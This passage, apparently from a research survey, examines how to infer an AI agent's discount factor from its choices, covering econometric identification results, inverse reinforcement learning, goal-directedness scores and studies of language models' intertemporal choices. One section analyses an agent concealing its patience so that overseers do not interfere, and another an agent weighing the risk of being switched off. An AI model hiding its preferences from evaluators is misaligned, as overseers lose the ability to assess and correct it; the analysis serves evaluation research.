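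The myopic farmer's goal looks contrived, and the patient farmer's is simpler to state. That is a reasonable ground for thinking a real farmer is patient, but it comes from what we know about farmers, not from the farmer's choices. The myopic explanation is less far-fetched for AI systems, because a model whose only goal is to impress an assessor of long-term profit has almost exactly the same reward as the myopic farmer.

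### Changing the delay

Suppose the crop now takes ten days to ripen, while the prices stay the same. The later sale is worth 15 × 0.95¹⁰ = 9.0 to the patient farmer, who therefore sells the unripe crop for 10. The myopic farmer still gets 11.6 from keeping the crop, and so keeps it. If the experimenter lengthens the delay one day at a time, the patient farmer waits for seven days but not for eight. This implies that γ is between 0.944 and 0.951, assuming that the farmer discounts exponentially and values 15 units one and a half times as much as 10.

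The test assumes that the reward for keeping the crop does not depend on how long it takes to ripen. A myopic farmer who got 11.6 from keeping a five-day crop and 9.0 from keeping a ten-day crop would make the same choices as the patient farmer in both cases. We can always explain the behaviour as myopic in this way if we treat the delay as part of the state, so the experimenter has to rule this explanation out by assumption. The farmer also has to know that the delay has changed.

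With noisy agents, even this assumption and two delays may not be enough. Suppose a farmer chooses once between selling now and committing to wait t days, gets w units of enjoyment from waiting, and follows the logit model with a precision of 1. The logarithm of the odds of waiting is then

w + 15·γ^t − 10.

Suppose the farmer waits 83 per cent of the time when the delay is five days and 27 per cent when it is ten. Subtracting one equation from the other removes w and leaves 15·(γ⁵ − γ¹⁰) = 2.63. This equation has two solutions, γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.743.

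| Farmer | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, no enjoyment of waiting | 83% | 27% | 5% |
| γ = 0.743, waiting itself worth 8.2 | 83% | 27% | 17% |
| γ = 0, waiting itself worth 11.6 | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The second delay rules out the myopic farmer, and a third distinguishes the other two.

We can also sometimes detect that the assumption of a fixed w is false. No value of γ makes 15·(γ⁵ − γ¹⁰) larger than 3.75. If the farmer waited 90 per cent of the time at five days and 10 per cent at ten, the difference in log-odds would be 4.4, so some part of the model would have to be wrong.

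### What economists need to assume

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's discount factors from repeated decisions, such as when to replace a machine or whether to work. They see the choices and the circumstances but not the payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. If the payoff of one option is fixed in every state and the distribution of the noise is known, then for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the choices perfectly. With a discount factor of 0, those payoffs are the myopic copy's rewards, apart from a constant added in each state. Many researchers therefore assume a discount factor, such as 0.95.

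The alternative is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable changes a person's future prospects without changing the present payoff. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, from American drug insurance, patients paid 25 per cent of their costs while their yearly total was between $275 and $2,510, then the full price up to $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while a patient who looks ahead would cut back sooner if they were close to that figure late in the year. The restriction is that a given prescription has the same immediate payoff at two different totals below $2,510.

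Abbring and Daljord prove that such a restriction generally only narrows the possible discount factors, to a finite number if we exclude values very close to 1. Applied researchers had often assumed that it would determine a single value. In one of the paper's numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The same choices could come from someone who gives little weight to a large difference in future prospects (0.34) or a lot of weight to a small one (0.95).

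Some decisions are consistent with only one discount factor. When a bus company replaces an engine, the mileage returns to zero, so the future after a replacement does not depend on how worn the old engine was. The equation for the discount factor is therefore linear and has one solution, as long as the company's prospects differ enough between two mileages with the same running costs. If firms can enter and leave a market for free, however, their decisions carry no information about patience, because each period is a separate problem in which every firm takes the larger immediate profit. We would also learn nothing about the patience of an AI agent whose present choices do not affect its later options.

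Other assumptions can replace the exclusion restriction. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) recover the discount factor by assuming a particular formula for the payoffs. But all of these results also depend on assumptions about the distribution of the noise. Abbring and Daljord report Norets and Tang's finding that every discount factor fits the data again if the noise can have almost any distribution.

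The horizon of a quasi-hyperbolic agent is even harder to infer, because the agent has two discount parameters, β and δ. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) show that without further restrictions, any pair of values fits the observed choices. Two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of pairs, but realistic amounts of data still determine the product βδ much more precisely than either parameter. Agents with the same product can have very different horizons. At ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 458 steps for an agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, but 10 steps for one with β = 0.99 and δ = 0.6. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking instead for preference reversals, or for people who pay to restrict their own later choices.

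### Known discounting, unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a discount function and tries to infer the reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask how much about the reward can be inferred, even with unlimited data, when the agent does not discount exponentially.

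An agent's discount function may not determine its behaviour. For example, suppose an agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) can pay 1 unit for a gym membership, lose 16 by exercising at the next step and gain 30 at the step after. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. An agent that sticks to its first plan buys the membership and exercises, a naive agent buys it but then goes home, and a sophisticated agent goes home without buying it. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 would also go home without buying it, because the plan is worth −1.5 to it. Seeing an agent go home without buying a membership therefore does not tell us whether it is a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter or an exponential one.

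Even if we know both the discount function and how the agent deals with its own inconsistency, many rewards remain possible. Consider again the farmer with a weight of 0.774 per step, but suppose that waiting for the crop to ripen is itself worth 9.3 units and selling the ripe crop only 3. Waiting is still worth 9.3 + 0.774 × 3 = 11.6 in total. If we also adjust the reward for keeping a ripe crop, this modified farmer behaves exactly like the original. But their behaviour differs if we give both farmers γ = 0.87 per day, which halves a reward's weight with each step of delay. The original farmer then values waiting at 7.5 and sells, while the modified farmer values it at 10.8 and waits.

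Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal case. In nearly every environment where episodes must end, if two discount functions differ over the first step, then for any reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under one function but different behaviour under the other. We therefore cannot learn a reward from a short-term agent and rely on it to predict what a long-term agent with the same goal would do. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the error is when the observer assumes the wrong discount function. The example of the myopic farmer suggests that it could be large, since someone who assumed γ = 0 would expect the patient farmer to wait ten days for the ripe crop.

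### Other reasons for the same choice

Changing the delay also changes other things an agent may care about, such as risk. Risk can look like discounting, as it did with the crop that might rot. Suppose an agent gives every date full weight but expects a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone will stop it. If it has to be running to collect its rewards, it trades them off exactly as an agent with γ = 0.99 does. An agent with γ = 0.995 and a 0.5 per cent risk per step makes almost the same choices, because only the product of its discount factor and its chance of continuing matters, and 0.995 × 0.995 is about 0.99.

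An experimenter could separate the two by changing the risk while leaving the delay alone, or by offering an outcome that will arrive whether or not the agent is still running. An agent that wants a forest to exist in fifty years has no reason to value the forest less because someone may switch the agent off next week. If it is patient about the forest but impatient about rewards it must collect itself, the impatience probably comes from the risk. The relevant estimate of that risk is the agent's own, which may differ from the experimenter's.

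Access to lending also hides patience, because an agent that can lend and borrow freely should follow the interest rate whatever its γ. An experimenter can check for this by changing the rate. At 2 per cent a day, the agent should turn down 10 units today for anything above 11.0 in five days, and at 5 per cent for anything above 12.8. If the smallest delayed reward it accepts moves with the interest rate like this, that amount reflects the rate rather than the agent's patience. Using rewards that the agent can neither store nor trade avoids the problem. This may not help with a system that cannot lend or borrow but has learned from human text that an interest rate is the correct way to compare sums of money.

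An agent may also be choosing for someone else. A manager who sells crops for an owner in urgent need of cash will sell today, however patient the manager is. Similarly, an AI assistant might recommend what suits the user, or give the answer it expects from a typical person. The experimenter can vary facts about the owner, such as age or debts, while keeping the offer the same. If the choices change with those facts, they at least partly reflect the owner's interests. The agent may still have a preference of its own that the test has not measured.

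Concealment is the hardest case, because a patient agent has more reason to hide than an impatient one. Suppose the farmer with γ = 0.95 believes that waiting for the 15 units would reveal its patience, and that someone would then interfere in a way that makes it lose 0.1 units on every later day. Waiting would gain it 1.6 units, but it would lose 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9 units to the interference, so it sells immediately and looks just like an impatient farmer. If the later price rose to 20, waiting would be worth 5.5 units more than selling, which is more than the 1.9 it would lose. Larger stakes can therefore make hiding not worthwhile, but an agent that expected to lose more from exposure would need larger stakes still.

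Finally, an agent may take the sooner reward because it cannot work out how to get the later one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate unwillingness from inability. They test a model on the parts of a task, then use the results to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. They score its actual performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is full use of its abilities. The language models they tested in early 2025 measured the height of a block carefully when that was the only task, but took fewer measurements when it was one step in building a tower. Researchers testing patience could likewise check that an agent can carry out the delayed plan before treating its choice of the sooner reward as a preference.

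### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

Even if behaviour never singles out one explanation, we can still ask which of several stated explanations predicts it best. MacDermott and colleagues do this for goals with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The mouse in this example goes towards the cheese four times in five. The calculation starts with a causal model in which the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the position and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. It then adds a hypothesis about the goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Because a mouse might pursue this goal well or badly, the method finds the most random behaviour that reaches each average utility a mouse could achieve. Choosing the most random behaviour, which is the "maximum entropy" part of the method, avoids assuming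 anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success.

For a single decision, the resulting predictions have the same form as the logit model, with a precision λ that is larger for a more successful mouse. The method picks the λ that best predicts what the mouse really does, which in this case gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. It then scores the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual move:

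0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing would score ln ½ = −0.69. The MEG is the improvement over guessing, which is 0.19 here. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. With a series of decisions, the scores add up, and the prediction for each decision takes the later ones into account.

When we do not know the goal, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. This search tends to favour nearer and narrower goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a cliff, enlarging the goal area from one square to four. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest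 goal squares and so appeared to want only those.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one, as long as we allow every utility function over the earlier outcome. They conclude that an agent directed towards next week must also be directed towards tomorrow. In the crop example, the farmer can reach the later sale only by first owning a ripe crop, so a farmer who wants the sale will also appear to want the ripe crop. With the utility function left free, the hypothesis with the shorter horizon can never score lower than the one with the longer horizon, which is the same obstacle that the myopic copy presents.

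### An extension to discount functions

MEG adds up utility without discounting, and MacDermott and colleagues do not use it to compare discount functions, but it could be extended to do so. We would fix the utility of each dated outcome, multiply it by a candidate discount function D(t), and calculate a score for each candidate. We would also have to require λ to be positive. The original measure allows negative λ, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it. Without the restriction, a discount function could score highly even if it predicted the opposite of what the agent does.

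The following scores are for the farmer who waits 83 per cent of the time for a five-day crop and 27 per cent for a ten-day crop. They assume that only the payments of 10 and 15 matter.

| Hypothesis | Score, five-day offer only | Score, both offers |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five-day offer cannot distinguish γ = 0.95 from γ = 1, because a larger gap between the two options and a smaller λ give the same prediction. The second offer easily distinguishes them. Tests therefore need offers for which the hypotheses make different predictions, not just more choices of the same kind.

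The extension would also require us to state the utility function along with the discount function, because the farmer with γ = 0.743 who enjoys waiting would score 0.36 too. For a hyperbolic agent, we would have to say whether it is naive, sophisticated or committed to its first plan, because each version predicts different behaviour. A discount function with more adjustable parameters will tend to fit better by chance, so we should score it on choices that we did not use to set those parameters. Computing MEG also requires trying other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but may be impossible for a deployed system.

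### Can such a score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples are not serious problems for MEG. They object that in a grid with no cheese, random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese, because every way of moving is equally good at obtaining it. But MEG gives every mouse in that grid a score of zero, which sensibly records that the grid provides no evidence. They also point out that the measure assumes a single agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

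Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want to eat it now, to claim it now and eat it later, or only to stop being hungry. No list of goals covers every such possibility, and many of these possibilities predict the same run. A measure of preference horizon has to distinguish wanting to eat the cheese now from wanting to claim it for later, and the myopic copy shows that the difficulty of telling them apart would remain even with perfect data from one environment.

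Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify from a classifier's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in too many different ways for this method to work. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the classifiers were tiny and the program saw only their raw weights, not what they did with any input.

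Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. That is enough for comparing discount functions. Once we have chosen the candidate explanations and fixed the payments and data, anyone who does the calculation will find that γ = 0.95 predicts the farmer's choices better than γ = 0.9. This comparison cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of. For example, the farmer might enjoy waiting. Once somebody proposes that explanation, a fifteen-day offer can test it against discounting, because one predicts that the farmer will wait 5 per cent of the time and the other 17 per cent.

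## What choice tests show about language models

Several studies have asked language models to choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, and compared their choices with people's. The results so far conflict. A 2024 study found that language models discount the future more steeply than people do, while a study from June 2026 found that they discount it several times less steeply.

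Nobody pays the model in these tests, and its answer may be advice, imitation or a repetition of answers from a published experiment rather than its own preference.

### Finding where a model switches

The 2024 study *LLM economicus?* offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay and an immediate amount between $0 and $1,000. The delay ranged from one month to fifty years. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so each model answered each of the 217 questions 100 times. For each delay, the study defined a model's indifference point as the immediate amount that the model chose in half of its answers. It then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these points.

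Only three models passed an initial check that their answers made sense: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's Gemini Pro. All three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment by Howard Rachlin and colleagues, whose design the study followed. The curve fitted the two GPT-4 models' choices very closely, with R² values of 0.99 and 0.97. Gemini Pro's R² was only 0.57, so a single k describes its choices poorly. The evidence that language models are less patient than people therefore comes from only two or three models.

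Four of the other six (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2) failed because they preferred nothing now to some money later, which probably means that they did not understand the question. The remaining two failed because the value they placed on the $1,000 did not fall steadily as the delay grew. The check would also have excluded a completely myopic agent, so the study could not have found one. An agent with γ = 0 values $1,000 next month no more than nothing now, so it would pick between them at random and fail.

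In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) kept the immediate amount at $1,000 and varied the later amount from $500 to $30,000, with delays of one to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices to find the later amount that the model would choose as often as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, money at that delay has a weight of one half. They left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve.

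A hyperbolic curve fit these weights closely for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but an exponential curve did not. Among the models tested, those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. With hyperbolic discounting, GPT-4o's preference between two sums due on different fixed dates could reverse as the dates approached, if it always measured delays from the present.

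Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays. This does not follow, because a curve can flatten at a very low level. With k = 1 per month, for example, a reward five years away has a weight of only 0.016. To know how patient GPT-4o is, we need the value of k as well as the shape of the curve.

### An interest rate with a reliability score

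In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-year offers, for example, ranged from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. Each model considered each of the 240 offers 20 times, with the order of the two options reversed half the time.

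A perfectly consistent model would refuse every offer below some amount and accept every offer above it. Fish and colleagues therefore look for the yearly interest rate, between 0 and 20 per cent, whose cut-off comes closest to the model's choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's choices and those the cut-off implies.

Suppose a model always refuses one-year offers up to $105, accepts half the time from $106 to $110, and always accepts from $111. Its acceptance rate is off by one half on five of the 20 offers, so the average distance is 2.5/20 and the reliability score is 1 − 2.5/20 = 0.875. Any interest rate from about 5 to 10 per cent fits these choices equally well, so a fairly high score does not guarantee a precise estimate of the rate. A model that chose at random every time would score 0.5 rather than 0.

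All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. At the one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a lower implied interest rate and a higher reliability score than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A low score could mean that a model is steadily impatient rather than erratic, because the scoring rule considers only a limited range of rates. For example, a model that would wait a month for $103, but never for less, is perfectly consistent. However, its choices imply a rate of about 35 per cent a year, which is outside that range, so it would score only about 0.74 for that delay.

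In a separate check, Fish and colleagues told each of 15 models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1 to 20 per cent, and offered amounts close to the break-even point. The models were right at least 90 per cent of the time. They can evidently apply almost any degree of patience in that range when asked, so arithmetic mistakes do not explain how patient their default choices are.

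### The Kirby questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues had given to heroin patients and a control group. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum after a number of days. One offers $20 today or $55 in seven days. Someone who discounts hyperbolically at rate k finds these equally good if 55/(1 + 7k) = 20, which gives k = 0.25 per day, so anyone with a lower k should wait. Other questions have different break-even values. A person's estimated k is the value that fits the most answers, and the consistency score is the share of answers that fit it.

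The third column of the table shows, for each k, how much someone would want in a year instead of $100 today, assuming the hyperbolic curve still holds at that delay.

| Who answered | k per day | Wanted in a year instead of $100 now | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $191 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $158 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | $158 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | $158 | 93% |
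| Human controls | 0.013 | $575 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $250 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $191 | 89% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $1,013 | 94% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small models, with about four and eight billion parameters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of the human controls. The threefold difference comes from comparing a model playing a heroin user with people who were not heroin users. Without role-playing, the models' rates were five to eight times lower.

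The models look extremely patient only when compared with these people. Someone with k = 0.0016 would choose $100 today over $150 in a year, giving up a 50 per cent return. The highest one-year offer in Fish and colleagues' test was $120, so a model with this k would have refused every one-year offer.

### Moving the amount until the answer changes

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later amount in the same 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate one, until they found the dollar amount at which the model changed its answer. A model with a stable hyperbolic preference should yield the same k with both methods. With k = 0.0025, for example, it should prefer $31 today to any amount below $31.54 in seven days, and wait for anything more.

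Qwen3-4B's median k on this test was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire's estimate and higher than the human controls' 0.013. The table shows how many of the 27 questions the search found a switch point for, and the median k for those questions.

| Model and format | Default: switch points | Default: median k | As a heroin user: switch points | As a heroin user: median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
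| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 26 | 0.018 | 24 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 10 | 0.037 | 3 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 8 | 0.057 | 9 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 12 | 0.046 | 13 | 0.012 |

The first row is the most informative because it covers nearly all the questions. In the other default conditions, the median leaves out more than half of them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switch point as extreme impatience, since some models kept taking the immediate money even when the later sum was 20 times as large. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $85 in seven days, mentioning possible inflation. It still chose the $31 when the later sum reached $620.

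But a missing switch point can also mean the opposite. When Qwen3-8B played a heroin user and reasoned before answering, it chose to wait on 22 of the original 27 questions. The search found no switch point on 14 questions, so the model had originally chosen to wait on at least nine of those. In one case, again as a heroin user, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 immediately, and described this as impulse control. Normally, only an agent with γ above 1, which prefers a reward simply because it is later, would make that choice.

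Some switch points were precise but seemed arbitrary. Offered $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days, Qwen3-4B took the $47 when the later sum was $924 but chose to wait when it was $925. In both cases, the model gave almost identical written reasoning for taking the money today. The exact switch point may therefore depend more on small differences in the prompt than on how the model values time.

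### Choosing under a deadline

The same paper also reports a test of 30 models on choices between two investments. One pays $20,000 in six months, and the other pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most of the prompts told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. At horizons of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so it is the only coherent choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measure coherence only at these three horizons. Neither option pays in time at horizons below six months, and both do at horizons beyond ten years.

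Each model answered 960 prompts, which covered every combination of ten time conditions, the three later amounts, two orders of presentation, two ways of labelling the options and eight framings. Nine of the time conditions set a horizon, from one month to fifty years, and the tenth set none. The framings included choosing as the head of a household and choosing as a committee.

Only large commercial models reached 95 to 100 per cent coherence, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Most openly available models with about four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50 per cent. Qwen3-4B scored 24 per cent, and at a two-year horizon it chose the ten-year investment 82 per cent of the time.

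Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, scored 50 per cent, mostly by picking whichever option came first. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the order of the options, its choice changed in at least 94 per cent of cases at these horizons. The size of the later reward made almost no difference to its choice.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models are coherent without reasoning about the deadline. These models almost always took the $20,000 at horizons below ten years and the larger sum at ten years, as if following a rule that anything under ten years is short-term. But with payments at six months and ten years, that rule and correct reasoning give the same answer at every horizon that has a single right answer. Moving the later payment to three years would distinguish them, because a model that reasons about the deadline would then switch at three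 years, while one that follows the rule would still switch at ten.

The deadline test measures a model's ability to apply a horizon that someone else has chosen, much as Fish and colleagues' check measures its ability to apply an interest rate. Even an agent that cared only about giving a good answer today would have reason to pass, so passing does not show a long-term preference.

The prompts without a horizon are closer to a test of preference, because they do not specify how far ahead to look. The table shows how often five models chose the ten-year investment on those prompts.

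| Model | $20,000 option first | $20,000 option second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |

The first three models favour the larger, later sum in either order. The last two mostly pick whichever option comes second, so the moderate long-term preference in their overall figures is largely an effect of the order.

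### Why the 2024 and 2026 results disagree

The same model can appear more or less patient than people depending on the test. Qwen3-4B is more patient than the human controls on the fixed questionnaire but less patient when experimenters vary the later amount. In a third test, which used investment prompts, both versions of Qwen3-4B preferred $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months more than 90 per cent of the time when there was no deadline. An agent with a hyperbolic discount function would have that preference only if its k were below about 0.0015 per day.

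| Test of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | Implied k per day | Compared with human controls (0.013) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 fixed questions | 0.0025 | more patient |
| Same questions, varying the later amount | 0.018 (median) | less patient |
| $20,000 in six months or $100,000 in ten years | below 0.0015 | more patient |

Part of this difference may come from the size of the sums. People discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, and a model trained on human text may do the same. The investment prompts also offer no immediate reward, which matters if the model gives special weight to money it can have today. But neither point explains the gap between the first two rows, which have the same immediate amounts and delays.

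The two studies also compare models with different groups of people. Rachlin's participants considered $1,000 at delays of up to fifty years, while Kirby's considered much smaller sums over days or months. People discount small sums more steeply, so the same people would look more impatient on Kirby's questions. A model whose k fell between the two groups would look more impatient than Rachlin's participants but more patient than Kirby's. *LLM economicus?* does not state the unit of time for its k, which makes it hard to check whether this happened.

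The studies also tested different models. The 2024 result comes from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and an early Gemini, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to later models. Newer models may really make more patient choices. The best evidence for this is Fish and colleagues' comparison of two generations of Claude Sonnet, because both answered the same questions. However, it covers only one pair of models at one delay.

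Whether a model reasons before it answers can affect its choice. *LLM economicus?* told models to answer first and give a reason afterwards, while Fish and colleagues asked them to think through the decision. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B was much less willing to wait when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its arguments about liquidity and opportunity cost are common in writing about finance, but they make little sense when the later sum is 20 times as large and arrives in a week.

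Because the two studies differ in so many ways, they provide little evidence that language models in general became more patient between 2024 and 2026. They also do not show whether language models are more or less patient than people.

### A preference, advice or imitation

Fish and colleagues' test is the clearest example of asking a model for advice. The model chooses for a user it knows nothing about, so the interest rate implied by its choices may reflect what it knows about bank interest.

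In another test, Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names. Differences between the six models explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in implied interest rates, and the names had no significant effect. Either a stable preference or a stable rule for giving advice would produce this result. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did choose differently for men's and women's names, in the same direction as the difference an international survey had found between men and women. This looks more like a guess about what the user would want than the model's own preference.

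With the heroin-user prompts, the models' task is clearly imitation. On the fixed questionnaire, playing this role raised k by about 60 per cent in both Qwen3 models, while Kirby's heroin patients had a k about 90 per cent higher than the controls. But in the search for switch points, the role reduced Qwen3-8B's median k. When the model reasoned before answering, it often wrote about recovery and learning to delay gratification. Kirby had measured patients' actual choices, but the model was probably drawing on texts about how people in treatment should behave.

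*LLM economicus?* gave the models no role in its questions about waiting. It asked them to choose between two sums without saying whose money it was. The same paper found that in choices about risk, GPT-4 behaved differently when it played a teenager or a senior citizen than when it advised one. The role could matter just as much in choices about time, so it is unclear what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify one.

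In their general question format, Mazeika and colleagues ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, which comes closest to asking about its own preference. They also tested whether such preferences carry over to questions the model answers freely, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings are more than a by-product of having to answer "A" or "B", although it does not concern time. Questions about money have a further problem, because a language model has no obvious use for $1,000, now or later.

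*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a prompt can change a model's choices. It compares the model's choices after a prompt that favours the future with its choices after one that favours the present, and calls the difference the manipulability of the model's time orientation. For example, if a model chose the later reward 90 per cent of the time after the first prompt and 20 per cent after the second, the difference would be 70 percentage points.

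Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, did choose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but they adapted only partly to the identity of the person or the country in the question. Mazyaki and colleagues regard manipulability as useful in an assistant, which should be able to serve both patient and impatient users. Manipulability also makes preferences harder to measure, because a model that readily adopts whatever orientation the prompt suggests may also respond to hints in a prompt that the experimenter thinks is neutral.

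They also report that the models which reasoned correctly about time orientation were future-oriented when they answered as AI decision-makers. This could be a real preference, but the models could equally be imitating how an AI system is expected to choose, since people often write about AI as rational and unemotional. An experimenter could test this by asking a model to play an impulsive AI system. If it did so as readily as it plays an impulsive person, the future-oriented answer would probably be another role.

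None of these studies isolates the model's own preferences. They show how a model answers in a given role, and *LLM economicus?* acknowledges that its method assumes a model would act on its answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for temporal preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but their questionnaires alone cannot show whose preference the answers express.

### Occasional patience behind the scores

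A model can have a high reliability score and still be patient occasionally. Suppose a model refuses every one-year offer in Fish and colleagues' test nine times out of ten, and the tenth time uses an interest rate of 3 per cent and accepts every offer of $104 or more. It then accepts each of 17 of the 20 offers a tenth of the time. The best-fitting interest rate is close to 20 per cent, and the average distance is 1.7/20, which gives a reliability score of 0.915. This is higher than the score of the model that wavered only between $106 and $110.

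The implied interest rate describes the impatient majority of this model's answers, and neither it nor the reliability score shows that a tenth of the answers are patient. A model that was patient nine times out of ten would get the same reliability score. The individual answers would show the difference, because the usually impatient model would accept those 17 offers about 34 times out of 340. Experimenters looking for occasional long-term preference should therefore publish how often the model accepts each offer.

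The effect of option order can also be mistaken for occasional patience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment in 55 per cent of its answers without a deadline. Most of the variation in these answers disappears when we separate the two orders, although the answers within each order still vary a little. Someone who saw only the overall figure might think that the model's discount function changed from one occasion to the next.

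Several of these studies average over both orders, which removes position bias from the average but not from the individual answers. A model that always picks the first option then appears exactly indifferent between the two. Fish and colleagues' reliability score detects this, because such a model would accept every offer half the time and score 0.5. If a model scores 0.80, position alone can have determined its responses to at most two fifths of the offers.

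GPT-5.4's answers look more like a preference. With no deadline, the model always chose the later investment when that investment paid $300,000 or $500,000. When the later investment paid $100,000, the model chose it 75 per cent of the time if the $20,000 option came first in the list and 50 per cent if the $20,000 option came second. Waiting for the $100,000 earns a return equivalent to about 18.5 per cent a year. An agent with a discount rate near that figure would find the two options almost equally good, so noise or list order could easily decide its choice.

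In some models, the framing of the question changed the share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points. This resembles a compartmentalised agent, which is patient about some matters and impatient about others. Models differed most when the question emphasised long-term thinking or described the decision as a personal choice. But emphasising long-term thinking practically tells the model what to choose, so a change under that framing is more likely to come from following the prompt than from being patient about a particular kind of matter.

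How often a language model makes patient choices also depends on how randomly it picks its words, a setting that its developer or user can adjust. When *LLM economicus?* turned this randomness off, each model gave the same answer to the same prompt in all ten attempts. A model that chooses to wait in 10 per cent of its answers at the usual setting would then choose to wait either every time or never for a given prompt. The models' overall pattern of choices across prompts changed little, so the remaining variation came from the wording and the amounts.

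## Tests of acting agents and of models' internal representations

Questionnaires record only which option a model names. Some researchers instead place an agent in an environment where giving up reward at one step raises its reward later. Others look for time preference in the numbers a language model computes while producing an answer.

### A unit test for myopia

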